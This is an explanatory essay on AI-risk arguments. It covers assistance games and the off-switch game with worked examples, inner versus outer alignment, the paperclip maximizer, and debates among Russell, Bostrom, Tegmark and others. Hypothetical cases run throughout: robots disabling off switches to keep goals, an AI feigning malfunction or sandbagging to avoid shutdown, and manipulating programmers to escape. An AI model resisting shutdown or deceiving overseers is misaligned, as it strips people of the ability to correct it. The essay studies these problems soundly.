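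For example, our cleaning robot might start out 50% sure that its owner wants to keep the children's drawings. She picks one up off the floor and sticks it on the fridge. The robot thinks there is a 90% chance she would do this if she wanted to keep the drawings and a 10% chance if she didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants to keep them is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

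The owner may also have put the drawing on the fridge because she knew the robot was watching. This possibility distinguishes an assistance game from ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine works out what someone wants by observing behaviour that its presence doesn't affect.

The approach resembles Bostrom's example of a machine that must carry out the wishes in a sealed letter, except that the evidence comes from what people do. It also gives the robot less reason to tamper with its reward. *Book review* explains that a robot that can't observe the true reward directly knows that changing a signal inside its own hardware won't increase that reward.

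Russell lists several results about assistance games. Under certain assumptions about its initial beliefs, a robot that solves the game has non-negative value to people. It generally avoids changing parts of the world whose value it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing about human preferences, it will take actions that give people more options.

Russell also describes several remaining problems. People don't always act on their preferences, so a machine that assumed perfect rationality might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that the person wanted to lose. Different people want incompatible things. Preferences also change, and Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. If a machine can influence that change, it might gradually make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Russell blames social media algorithms for doing this, so replacing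 clicks with human preferences as the objective doesn't automatically solve the problem.

### The off switch in numbers

A machine with a fixed objective, like the robot that rolled away from its off switch, has a reason to resist being shut down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows how uncertainty about the objective could change this. In the game, a robot considering an action can bypass the human and act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

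Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. The human knows which is true and permits the action only if it is good.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (70%) | If the action is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 7 |

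The robot does best to let the human decide. If $U$ is the value of the action to the human, its incentive to do so is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0) = 7 - 1 = 6$$

The robot benefits from letting the human decide because it learns from the decision whether the action is good. If the human switches it off, the robot infers that the action would have been bad. Since its goal is to do what is good for the human, it does better by not acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, the robot never has a reason to disable the switch. It has a positive reason to leave the switch alone if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

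The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it sees a 99% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 1% chance that it is worth −20, acting is worth 9.7 on average and waiting is worth 9.9, so waiting gains it 0.2. If it is completely sure the action is good, waiting gains it nothing.

This matters because people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the stakes. In the original example, waiting is worth $7 - 13\varepsilon$, so the robot still prefers it to acting unless the human is wrong more than about 46% of the time. For the robot that is 99% sure, an error rate of just over 2% is enough to make it bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and they find the same trade-off. They don't think a robot should always defer. For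 example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

Later work supports the role of uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only partly rational, a robot that leaves its switch alone must be uncertain about what the human wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. They also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

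*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* raises a related objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*. A robot defers to people because they know something about its objective that it doesn't. It would do even better to learn this by observing them, and once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. The reviewer allows that this may be fine if the robot has reached the right conclusion. But a robot that started with a wrong assumption could also become confident and stop accepting correction, just when people most need to correct it.

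The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) illustrates the objection with an imaginary machine that its builders have only partly aligned. Its goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, and people hope this will persuade it to let them switch it off. Instead it asks them, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The machine was uncertain about human preferences, as Russell's second principle requires, but its goal took only one of them into account.

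### A robot with another goal

The paperclip machine fails because the off-switch calculation assumes that the robot already has human benefit as its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say explicitly that the robot's goal is "by design" to optimize the human's utility, even though it doesn't know exactly what that utility is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also includes this goal in its description of the game. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell compares the robot with an employee whom an employer has to motivate, but says the robot has no interests of its own.

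Suppose training has left our cleaning robot with a different goal, putting paper in the bin. It is about to clear a pile of paper that has a 30% chance of including the children's drawings. If the drawings are there, its owner will switch the robot off. Otherwise, she will let it throw the pile away. Clearing the pile is worth 5 to the robot in both cases. If it disables its off switch, it gets 5. If it lets her decide, it expects $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$. So it is better off disabling the switch, even though its owner is perfectly rational and knows exactly what is in the pile.

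Even if this robot were very unsure whether its owner wants to keep the drawings, it wouldn't defer to her, because what she wants has no bearing on its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a similar case in which the switch goes off at random. Waiting then never beats the better of the other two options, because the robot learns nothing from the shutdown about the value of the action. The owner's decision is equally uninformative to a robot with an unrelated goal. Such a robot might still let her decide while it is too weak to resist, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it would have no lasting reason to do so.

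*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper, states similar conditions explicitly. Deference depends on the agent having well-founded uncertainty about its objective and correctly treating humans as the source of that objective. Designers build these conditions into assistance games, but training may not produce agents that meet them.

Russell's replacement therefore keeps an important part of the standard model, because people still have to give the machine an objective, which is to satisfy human preferences. They no longer have to write down everything they value, and that is a real improvement if the danger lies in an incomplete objective. But Russell's first principle is itself a goal in the machine, and it gives the machine its reason to consult people. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a reader's enthusiastic summary of the book, overlooks this when it concludes that people must avoid putting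 goals "in the machine" and build systems that consult them instead.

Some of Russell's reviewers doubt that anyone knows how to give a machine this objective. *Book review* notes that researchers can give a machine an objective by showing it many correct examples or by rewarding something easy to measure. Neither method obviously works for an objective that refers to "humans" and the preferences behind their behaviour, unless the machine has already learned a great deal. The blogger considers starting with an easier goal and replacing it later, much like Bostrom's motivational scaffolding, but worries that the machine might mistake its current guess about people's preferences for the objective itself and then resist learning more. The blogger guesses that Russell's principles have a 5% or 10% chance of being a good solution to AI risk, but thinks that is enough to justify a fair amount of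 research.

*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* focuses on the person whose preferences the robot is supposed to learn. The robot's designers have to specify which part of its picture of the world will be the human before that picture exists. If they get this slightly wrong, the robot could carefully work out and serve the "preferences" of something that isn't a person. The reviewer expected the robot's picture to become accurate, since accuracy is useful for almost any goal, but saw no similar pressure for its objective to point at the right thing.

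Deep learning makes the difficulty more general, because networks with different goals can behave identically in training. Some might be uncertain about what people want and look to them for evidence, like the robot in an assistance game. Others might have learned to ask permission because asking earned reward, and might stop when it no longer seems to earn any. So some alignment researchers like assistance games as a description of how a machine should treat people but don't expect them to show how to build such a machine. Russell's proposal addresses outer alignment but leaves inner alignment unsolved.

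Russell comes closest to answering this objection in *If We Succeed*, where he expects AI to move away from relying on deep learning from start to finish within about ten years. Engineers would build systems from separate parts with well-defined meanings, based on logic and probability theory, and use deep learning mainly to connect them to raw data such as images. People could then analyse what the system knows and how it reasons, and it might have a definite place for an objective, as Bostrom wanted. But Russell also says the parts could themselves be learned from data, which would again raise the question of whether the machine had learned what its designers intended.

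Russell makes this prediction partly because deep learning systems often pick up accidental patterns in their training data and fail in new conditions, as the paper-collecting robot did. He treats this as a performance problem that may lead engineers to choose other methods, and does not discuss it as a way for a machine to acquire the wrong goal. He acknowledged that many people disagreed with his prediction, and more than four years later the leading systems are still large neural networks.

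## King Midas, genies and paperclips in talks

Bostrom and Russell also explained the danger in TED talks, Bostrom in 2015 and Russell in 2017. Each spoke for about a quarter of an hour and told the story of King Midas. Russell paired it with a warning the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1960.

### Wiener's warning

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he began by rejecting the common belief that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it. He cited checkers programs that reviewed their past games and adjusted the weight they gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

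Wiener worried mainly that a machine may work so fast that it finishes before anyone understands what it is doing. If a bottle factory runs on a program that maximizes output, unsold bottles may bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines with magic in old stories. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a charm to wish for £200, and his son's employer brings him £200 as compensation for the son's death. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they can't interfere with in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

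In his TED talk, Russell quoted only the part about the purpose and left out the condition about interfering in time. He kept the condition in his slides for another talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, where he jokingly credited the quotation to both Wiener and King Midas, though Wiener's article doesn't mention Midas. People who worried about AI had found the article before either TED talk. A 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, pointed out how much it overlapped with the forum's own discussions.

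One of Wiener's stories doesn't fit his explanation that they are all about literal-minded magic. In the tale from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a jar and frees a genie who has vowed to kill him. Wiener told the tale at greater length in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), where the genie at first meant to reward whoever freed him but over the ages decided to kill that person instead. The fisherman hadn't asked for anything, so better wording couldn't have helped him. He saved himself by talking the genie back into the jar.

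In his 1950s book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had compared a machine that can't learn to the monkey's paw, because it follows its instructions literally, and a machine that can learn to the genie, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions people would have made or would accept. He gave the example of a chess machine that learns and doesn't have the rules of chess built in as fixed constraints, which might turn without notice into a machine that does something else entirely. He had made a similar point in a 1949 essay, later excerpted by Vice, writing that any independence people give a learning machine is also "possible defiance of our wishes".

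By the time he wrote *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener expected learning machines to follow instructions literally too. If people set one to win a war game, it would win even by exterminating its own side, unless their definition of victory ruled that out. Wiener had therefore described both machines that follow bad instructions and machines that depart from their instructions, and the TED talks took up the first kind.

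### The parts of the story

Most of the stories people tell about AI risk have the same four parts as the story of Midas, but the fisherman's story does not.

| Story | Who asks | The request | Who or what grants it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas | Midas | Everything he touches should turn to gold | A god | His food and family turn to gold |
| The monkey's paw | A father | £200 | A magic charm | His son dies and the employer pays £200 |
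| Bostrom's smile machine | Its makers | People should smile | A superintelligent machine | People can't stop grinning |
| The fisherman and the genie | Nobody | None | A genie | The genie decides to kill his rescuer |

Midas could have avoided disaster by asking for something else. So could the father and, if anyone could find the right words, the people who built the smile machine. In each case the harm comes from the difference between what the person wanted and what they asked for, and whoever grants the wish adds nothing to it. In Ovid's version, Bacchus is sorry that Midas chose so badly and later takes the gift back, but the god's own wishes don't cause the harm.

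The Midas story doesn't fit the cleaning robot that learned to collect paper even though its owners rewarded it correctly. To match that case, the king would have to ask for exactly the right thing and get something else. Rewording his wish wouldn't help, because the fault would lie in whatever was granting it. The story also leaves out training. The god understands Midas's one-sentence wish, whereas the robot's owners can only reward what it does and hope it learns the goal they have in mind.

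Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, removed the granter's mind altogether in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until something suitable happens. It can also favour some outcomes over others by resetting them less often. If $P_0(o)$ is the ordinary probability of an outcome $o$ and $r(o)$ is the probability that the device resets it, the outcome finally happens with probability

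$$P(o) \propto P_0(o)\,\bigl(1 - r(o)\bigr)$$

Suppose your mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't go in yourself. The device doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. To see why, using invented numbers, suppose that a rescue by firefighters is ordinarily 1,000 times as likely as such an explosion. The explosion takes her much further, so suppose it is 10,000 times as likely as the rescue to escape a reset. The explosion is now ten times as likely as the rescue.

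You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall out of a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky argued that no list of exceptions would be long enough, because people care about too many things, including her health, her state of mind and the family dog. In his words, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie would be safe only if it already shared the values behind the wish, in which case nobody would need to make one.

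This conclusion shifts attention from the wish to the genie, but Yudkowsky didn't explain how a genie might come to have its values. The Outcome Pump can't help explain this because it has no values. In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He replied that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and that his argument was about the complexity of what people would have to get a machine to want. The essay is therefore about the content of the goal, and he meant it as one step in a longer argument.

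### Bostrom's talk

Early in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom says that programmers used to write knowledge into AI systems by hand and got out only what they had put in. Now, he says, they write algorithms that learn, often from raw data, much as an infant does. He applies this to knowledge and skills, but when he turns to goals a few minutes later, he describes people putting them into the system, as programmers once did with knowledge.

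He starts with the orthogonality thesis, though he doesn't use the name. The thesis leaves open where a machine's goal came from, but his first example begins, "Suppose we give an A.I. the goal to make humans smile." The story is much the same as in his book, except that the machine is useful or amusing while it is weak and takes control of the world before it forces people to grin. In his second example, a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis case, a machine turns the planet into a giant computer to solve a hard mathematical problem. He adds that the machine would have a reason to act against people, because they might stop it before it finds the answer.

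Bostrom calls these "cartoon examples" and doesn't expect things to go wrong in just these ways. He draws the general lesson that anyone who builds a powerful process to maximize some objective $x$ had better make sure the definition of $x$ includes everything they care about. Then he tells the story of Midas, whose daughter and food turn to gold, to illustrate what happens when people give such a process "misconceived or poorly specified goals". The passage, from the smiles to Midas, takes just over a minute and a half.

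He explains why people might be unable to switch off such a machine or keep it confined. It could, for example, pretend to malfunction and then manipulate the programmers when they looked at its code. He compares the machine to a genie that won't stay in its bottle forever. Unlike whatever grants Midas's wish, this genie plots against people. But escaping would help it with almost any goal, including one that people had given it, so the comparison involves only an instrumental subgoal.

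Bostrom's answer to the Midas problem is to build a machine that uses its intelligence to learn what people value, and whose motivation system makes it pursue those values or do what it predicts people would approve of. He does not recommend more careful wording, and says that spelling out everything people care about in a programming language such as C++ or Python would be "a task beyond hopeless". The proposal is a short version of the value learning in his book, and he is fairly optimistic that it can work.

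Bostrom then says that the machine's values must match ours both in familiar situations, where people can easily check how it behaves, and in every new situation it might meet. This condition applies directly to learned goals. The paper-collecting robot fails it in its new home. The smile machine, which was harmless until it became powerful enough to try something new, fails it too. The condition covers both faults without distinguishing them. Bostrom states it in about twelve seconds and gives no example.

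TED advertised the talk by asking whether smart machines will help preserve human values or "have values of their own". Bostrom's condition about new situations allows for machines of the second kind, but the machines in his stories have the goals people gave them.

### Russell's talk

In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) uses the name "King Midas problem" for cases where people state an objective that isn't what they really want. He quotes Wiener, says that Midas could have said the same thing, and describes gold as the purpose that Midas "put into the machine, so to speak". He then says that researchers now call this the value alignment problem, which suggests to his audience that alignment is mainly about stating the right objective.

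Russell adds that a machine with a fixed objective will resist being switched off. In his example, a robot that has to fetch coffee disables its off switch and perhaps tasers the other customers in Starbucks in case they interfere. Russell has the robot explain that it is defending an objective "that I have been given". He says that HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, likewise turns on its crew because its mission conflicts with what the humans want. In both cases the hostile behaviour is a subgoal of an assigned task.

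Both speakers reject the idea that people should simply write a better wish, but Russell makes this the centre of his talk. His three principles are meant to replace a machine that grants wishes literally with one that isn't sure what the wisher wants. A few months earlier, in Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016), he described how such a robot would have answered Midas. It would have treated his request as evidence of what he wanted rather than as final. It would have asked whether he really wanted his food, drink and relatives to turn to gold, and suggested that he point at particular objects and say a magic word instead.

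This robot is much more considerate than the god in the myth, but it too has no wishes of its own that could interfere. Russell says in the talk, "The robot does not have any objective of its own." He proposes this as part of the design, and he doesn't discuss how a robot built this way might end up with another objective.

He comes closer when he imagines a household robot that has to feed hungry children and finds the fridge empty. It cooks the cat, because it hasn't learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. The robot learned the wrong thing, rather than following a badly worded wish, but its mistake was about a fact about people. Its goal was still to give the family what they valued, so it would have spared the cat if someone had explained how much the cat mattered to them. The paper-collecting robot, by contrast, could learn exactly how much its owners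 love the children's drawings and still throw them away.

After the talk, TED's Chris Anderson asked what would stop a robot from reading literature, discovering that knowledge is better than ignorance, and "shifting its own goals and rewriting that programming". Russell answered that people want the robot to learn more about their objectives, and that it would become more certain only as it became more correct. He said its designers would make it interpret the evidence properly, so it would know, for instance, that books are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men.

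This explains how a robot could get better at pursuing a goal that it keeps, but not what would make it keep the goal. Anderson began by talking about programming robots "in ignorance", so Russell may have thought he was asking what happens when a robot stops being uncertain. Either way, a member of the public asked about self-arising goals almost as soon as he had heard the Midas story, and Russell answered about given ones.

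### Who wanted the paperclips?

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The popular version resembles the story of Midas because somebody tells a machine to make paperclips and it obeys far too well. This makes the danger look easy to avoid, since nobody needs to give a superintelligent machine such a silly order.

Yudkowsky says he intended a different story, according to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2023. In his version, the makers gave the machine some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to people. The paperclips stood for tiny molecular shapes that happen to satisfy that goal, which is why the entry now calls them squiggles. This is a failure of inner alignment, whereas the popular version is a failure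 of outer alignment. Nobody in Yudkowsky's version wanted paperclips, so a more sensible order wouldn't have prevented them.

He complained publicly about the popular version in October 2022, almost twenty years after the example first appeared, so the early texts are better evidence of what readers at the time could have learned from it.

In March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list about hostile AIs that would devote pure computational intelligence to making an infinite number of paperclips. He said this seems stupid to people only because they judge it with their full moral equipment. He was arguing that a very intelligent machine need not share human values, and he didn't explain in the passage how the AIs got their goal.

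Bostrom used the example the same year, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). An older LessWrong Wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, credited him with describing it first, whereas the Alignment Forum's entry credits Yudkowsky. Paperclips first appear in Bostrom's paper as a "completely arbitrary" goal that a superintelligence could have and would defend against any change. Later he explains that a superintelligence might end up with this goal if well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". The programmers didn't ask for paperclips, so this differs from the simplest popular version, but the mistake is still in their design, not in what a correctly designed system learned. Three sentences later he warns that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it.

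Yudkowsky (2004) was closer to the popular version in a reply to Keith Henson on another mailing list. Henson had suggested that a paperclip-making AI might consider what paperclips are for and switch to report covers or magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. His further remark that anyone who wants something else shouldn't build a "paperclip optimization process" treats the goal as the builder's choice. Earlier in the exchange, he had guessed that Henson was thinking of algorithms such as reinforcement on neural networks, which don't cleanly separate a system's knowledge from its goals. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine did separate them, unlike the trained systems that his later explanation fits best.

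Yudkowsky was already worried about trained systems by June 2006, when he was arguing with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard about a problem that he called "general to supervised learning and reinforcement", the methods Hibbard proposed to use. Hibbard (2006) quoted this in his reply and denied that Yudkowsky had demonstrated a general problem. These early messages don't connect the worry with paperclips.

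Ten years later he still used the example without explaining where the goal came from. In a summary that Econlib (2016) reprinted, the paperclip maximizer doesn't hate people but can use their atoms, and it seeks resources and better technology because these help it make paperclips. This reasoning applies whether somebody ordered the paperclips or training produced the goal by accident. Journalists had to supply the start of the story themselves. In *Frankenstein's paperclips*, an article that Innovation Toronto reposted, the AI "decides to amass as many paperclips as possible". That sounds like a self-arising goal, but the article gives no cause for it.

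Yudkowsky may well have had training in mind from the start, but readers of these early passages had no way to know it. The Alignment Forum's entry reports his explanation but still describes the remedy in the older terms, concluding that people would have to explicitly program a safe AI with human values, or with the ability and the goal of inferring them.

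## Replies to the robot-rebellion story, and what they deny

In the usual film about dangerous AI, a machine becomes conscious, comes to hate people and chooses a goal that nobody gave it, which is to get rid of them. Writers on AI risk have worked hard to tell the public that they worry about something else. An author can deny that one of the film machine's three features is necessary for danger without addressing the other two. Only the denial about chosen goals bears on self-arising goals, but because films combine all three features, an author who rejects the film can easily seem to reject everything in it.

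### Malice and consciousness

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls rolling his eyes at a *Daily Mail* headline in which Stephen Hawking warned about the rise of robots. He writes that such articles neatly summarize the scenario his AI colleagues don't worry about, and that they contain up to three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots.

He points out that if a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car has experiences. He also thinks people should worry about a machine's competence rather than its malevolence. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill because it is in the way, without hating ants. An AI also doesn't need a robot body to do harm, since it could use an internet connection to pay or manipulate people to act for it.

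None of this rules out goals that nobody gave the machine. Tegmark lists "machines can't have goals" among the myths he wants to correct. By his definition, a thing has a goal if its behaviour is easier to explain by its effects than by its causes, so a heat-seeking missile has the goal of hitting its target. This definition covers goals whether or not people chose them. But his everyday examples are missiles, mousetraps and dishwashers, and he says machines can obviously have goals because people can design them that way.

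The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris gave the TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), which has had more than six million views on TED's site. Harris says the likely danger is machines so much more competent than people that "the slightest divergence" between their goals and ours could destroy us, not machines that become "spontaneously malevolent". He too compares people to ants, which builders wipe out without a qualm to make way for a building, and he says machines could treat us the same way "whether they're conscious or not".

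Harris denies that machines will spontaneously become malevolent, but this doesn't rule out their developing goals of their own. He never says where a machine's goals come from or why they would differ from ours. He doesn't mention Midas or describe a programmer who words an objective badly. He says that machines smarter than people will begin to improve themselves, and that people may have only one chance to get the initial conditions right. A listener could take this as a warning about bad instructions or about goals that arise later, so the talk gives little support to the criticism that popular accounts leave out self-arising goals.

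The ant comparison fits self-arising goals rather well, because the ants never asked for a dam and no better request from them would have saved the anthill. But Midas suffers from his own wish. Tegmark uses both comparisons in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He first says that the dam builder doesn't hate ants but has different goals. He then uses Midas to explain why people can't just program AI not to hurt them, saying that obedient machines "will do exactly what we tell them to do; literally". The ant comparison leaves open where the machine's goals come from, while in the Midas comparison they come from a human request.

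Tegmark and Harris set aside malice and feeling. The cleaning robot that learned to collect paper bears nobody ill will when it throws out the children's drawings, and the story doesn't require it to feel anything, but the robot still has a goal that its owners didn't give it.

### "No need to posit"

Russell is the one who denies outright that catastrophe requires self-generated objectives. In *If We Succeed*, he quotes a 1951 lecture in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. The quoted words don't explain why machines would do so, but Russell believes Turing had in mind machines that pursue fixed objectives in conflict with human benefit. Russell writes that these objectives will be "ones that we ourselves have inserted", and that there is no need to posit an "emergent consciousness that spontaneously generates its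 own objectives". He says catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly.

This passage is the strongest support for the charge in these popular works, but its two halves make different claims. "No need to posit" means that a catastrophe could happen without self-generated objectives. It doesn't imply that machines never have such objectives, that the objectives would be harmless, or that nobody studies them.

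The phrase can still mislead, because people often use it to explain something that has already happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a house has a 10% chance of burning down because of faulty wiring and an independent 10% chance of burning down because of arson. The chance that it burns down is

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$$

If it does burn down, the probability of arson rises to $0.1/0.19$, or about 53%. If an investigator then finds that the wiring caught fire, the probability falls back to 10%, so the investigator can say there is no need to suppose arson and has good reason to stop looking for an arsonist.

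Now suppose the house is still standing. Learning that bad wiring could burn it down doesn't make arson any less likely, so if the owner repairs the wiring, she still has a 10% chance of losing the house. Russell's argument is like a warning to this owner, because he is writing about a future catastrophe. It gives people a reason to worry about the objectives they specify, but no reason to worry less about others. A reader who treats "no need to posit" as an investigator's conclusion will take it as a reason to stop considering those other objectives.

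The other half of Russell's sentence, which says the dangerous objectives will be "ones that we ourselves have inserted", is harder to defend. It is true by definition within the standard model, where people supply the objective. But Russell goes on to say that developers build almost all current AI systems within this model, and that the model makes the future he describes almost inevitable. Earlier in the essay he had discussed GPT-3, a large language model. If a system like GPT-3 has goals, nobody inserted them the way a programmer enters a destination into a route planner, and Russell later told the Senate forum that nobody knows what they are.

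He also mentions only one alternative to objectives that people insert, which is a conscious machine making up its own. The paper-collecting robot got its goal from training, so it fits neither description. A reader who has just learned to dismiss the idea of machines waking up, and who knows of no other way a machine could get a goal nobody chose, will naturally conclude that every dangerous goal comes from people.

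Two accounts of Tegmark's book restate this kind of argument differently. A review by Knowing Neurons, a neuroscience website, keeps the logic intact, reporting that robots, consciousness and malevolence "are not necessary conditions for concern". A study guide, Shortform's *The Top Life 3.0 Quotes About Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI that pretends to be less intelligent than it is so that people won't switch it off. It explains that this AI wouldn't be malfunctioning or turning evil, since it would be "pursuing the goal you gave it". The guide therefore assumes that people gave the AI its goal, although, as with Bostrom's treacherous turn, a goal picked up in training would explain the behavior equally well.

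### Pinker, LeCun and the drives nobody built in

Some critics of AI risk also reject the robot-rebellion story, but they draw a reassuring conclusion. Russell and the psychologist Steven Pinker both replied to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation on the website Edge. MIRI (2014), a research institute concerned with AI risk, said the conversation partly discussed points from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Five years later, in the article based on *Human Compatible*, Russell quoted and answered both Pinker and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed AI research at Facebook.

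Pinker complains that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence by assuming that very intelligent robots would develop goals such as deposing their masters. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his argument that history's megalomaniacal despots are products of natural selection, which shaped the brains of one species of primate, and not of intelligence as such. LeCun similarly sees no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them".

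Both men accept something close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since they deny that intelligence brings any particular goal with it. Russell accepts it too. He remarks that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it spontaneously refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. But he disagrees with them about what happens once a machine has some goal, replying that it will have drives such as self-preservation and resource acquisition anyway, "as subgoals of any objective we do build in". He says a machine would avoid death because it is hard to achieve objectives if you're dead, not because death is bad in itself for the machine.

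Tegmark answers the same objection without naming Pinker. He asks whether people should expect "alpha-male" traits only in creatures that evolved through vicious competition, and then describes a robot in a simple game. The robot scores points only by bringing sheep from a pasture to a barn before a wolf eats them. It has a reason to avoid a bomb on the field, because if it runs into the bomb it will rescue no more sheep. It also has a reason to explore, because there is a shorter path it hasn't found. If it explores thoroughly, it will discover a potion that makes it run faster and a gun that can shoot the wolf, and it will try to get both.

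Some invented numbers show how the bomb affects its choices. Suppose ten sheep are left. A path past the bomb would let the robot save all ten, but with probability $d$ the bomb destroys it before it saves any. A detour is safe but slow, and saves eight. The robot prefers the detour when

$$10\,(1 - d) < 8$$

which means when $d$ is greater than 0.2. At a 40% risk it takes the detour, since the short path would save only six sheep on average. At a 10% risk it runs past the bomb, since it can expect to save nine. Its score contains only sheep, and yet it protects itself to exactly the extent that doing so saves sheep.

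Self-preservation of this sort still depends on a given objective. If the robot could save every sheep by blowing itself up with the wolf, it would do so. If its makers removed its goal of protecting sheep and gave it no other, it would have no reason to avoid the bomb, and if they made destroying itself its only goal, it would seek the bomb out. Tegmark mentions this last exception and says that the argument covers "almost all goals". Russell's "any objective" is a slight exaggeration.

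His reply also covers only some of the traits on LeCun's list. It explains self-preservation, but jealousy isn't an obvious means to most ends, and Russell answers with a different list that includes resources and knowledge. The reply also applies only to a machine that can predict that being switched off would prevent it from succeeding. A chess program has an objective, but it doesn't defend its power supply, because it represents only the pieces on the board. Within these limits, the reply is good because it defeats the idea that a machine will be safe as long as nobody builds in a will to live, without assuming that any final goal arises by itself.

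Pinker had objected to stories in which robots *develop* goals, which raised the question of goals that nobody gave them. Russell took him to be talking about which objectives people put in, and traced the new goals back to an old one that somebody had chosen. He had answered Chris Anderson's question after the TED talk in much the same way. Russell's answer relies only on objectives that people build in, so it doesn't challenge LeCun's assumption that a machine's basic drives are the ones people build into it.

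That assumption could also fail because of training. Suppose the owners of our cleaning robot rewarded only clean floors, and it always cleaned more on days when it kept its battery full. It could have learned to want a full battery as a goal in itself. In a new home with a weak charger, it would then sit on the charger all day and leave the floor dirty, unlike the sheep robot, which gives up its safety as soon as that saves more sheep.

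Russell's example of the car can fail for a similar reason. In a route planner, the destination and the driving skill are separate, so engineers can improve one without changing the other. If they instead train a single network on more journeys, the same adjustments that make the car a better driver can also change what it tends to seek or avoid. For example, if journeys to certain addresses went badly, the car might learn to avoid them. The orthogonality thesis would still hold, because the car's greater intelligence would not have caused that change.

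### When a machine outgrows its goal

Besides subgoals, *Life 3.0* discusses how to align a machine's goals with people's. Tegmark divides this problem into getting the machine to learn, adopt and retain people's goals. He illustrates the difficulty of learning goals with a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. Adoption is a separate problem because, as Bostrom also argued, a machine can understand a goal without sharing it.

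Tegmark calls goal retention the thorniest of the three. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008, as Bostrom did later, that a capable machine would protect its final goals. Tegmark finds this plausible at first, since few people would accept a brain implant that made them cleverer but also made them want to kill their families. But he points out that a machine also has a reason to improve its understanding of the world, and a better understanding might undermine the goal. He imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It encourages compassion and churchgoing until it learns enough about people to conclude that souls don't exist.

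Tegmark also notes that children become more intelligent as they grow up, but don't keep all their early goals. His example is that few adults are motivated by watching *Teletubbies*. He sees no evidence that such changes stop above some level of intelligence. This is weak evidence about machines, because nobody designed children to keep their goals, but it is a reason not to treat Omohundro's argument as a guarantee.

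He then returns to the ants and imagines that they built you as a robot that shares their goals and helps them make better anthills, and that you gradually reach human intelligence. He asks whether you would spend the rest of your days on anthills, and whether a superintelligent machine might likewise find human goals vapid and "evolve new goals". The worry also appears in the short story that opens the book, where the team that builds an AI called Prometheus keeps it off the internet because they aren't sure how its goals will change as it improves itself.

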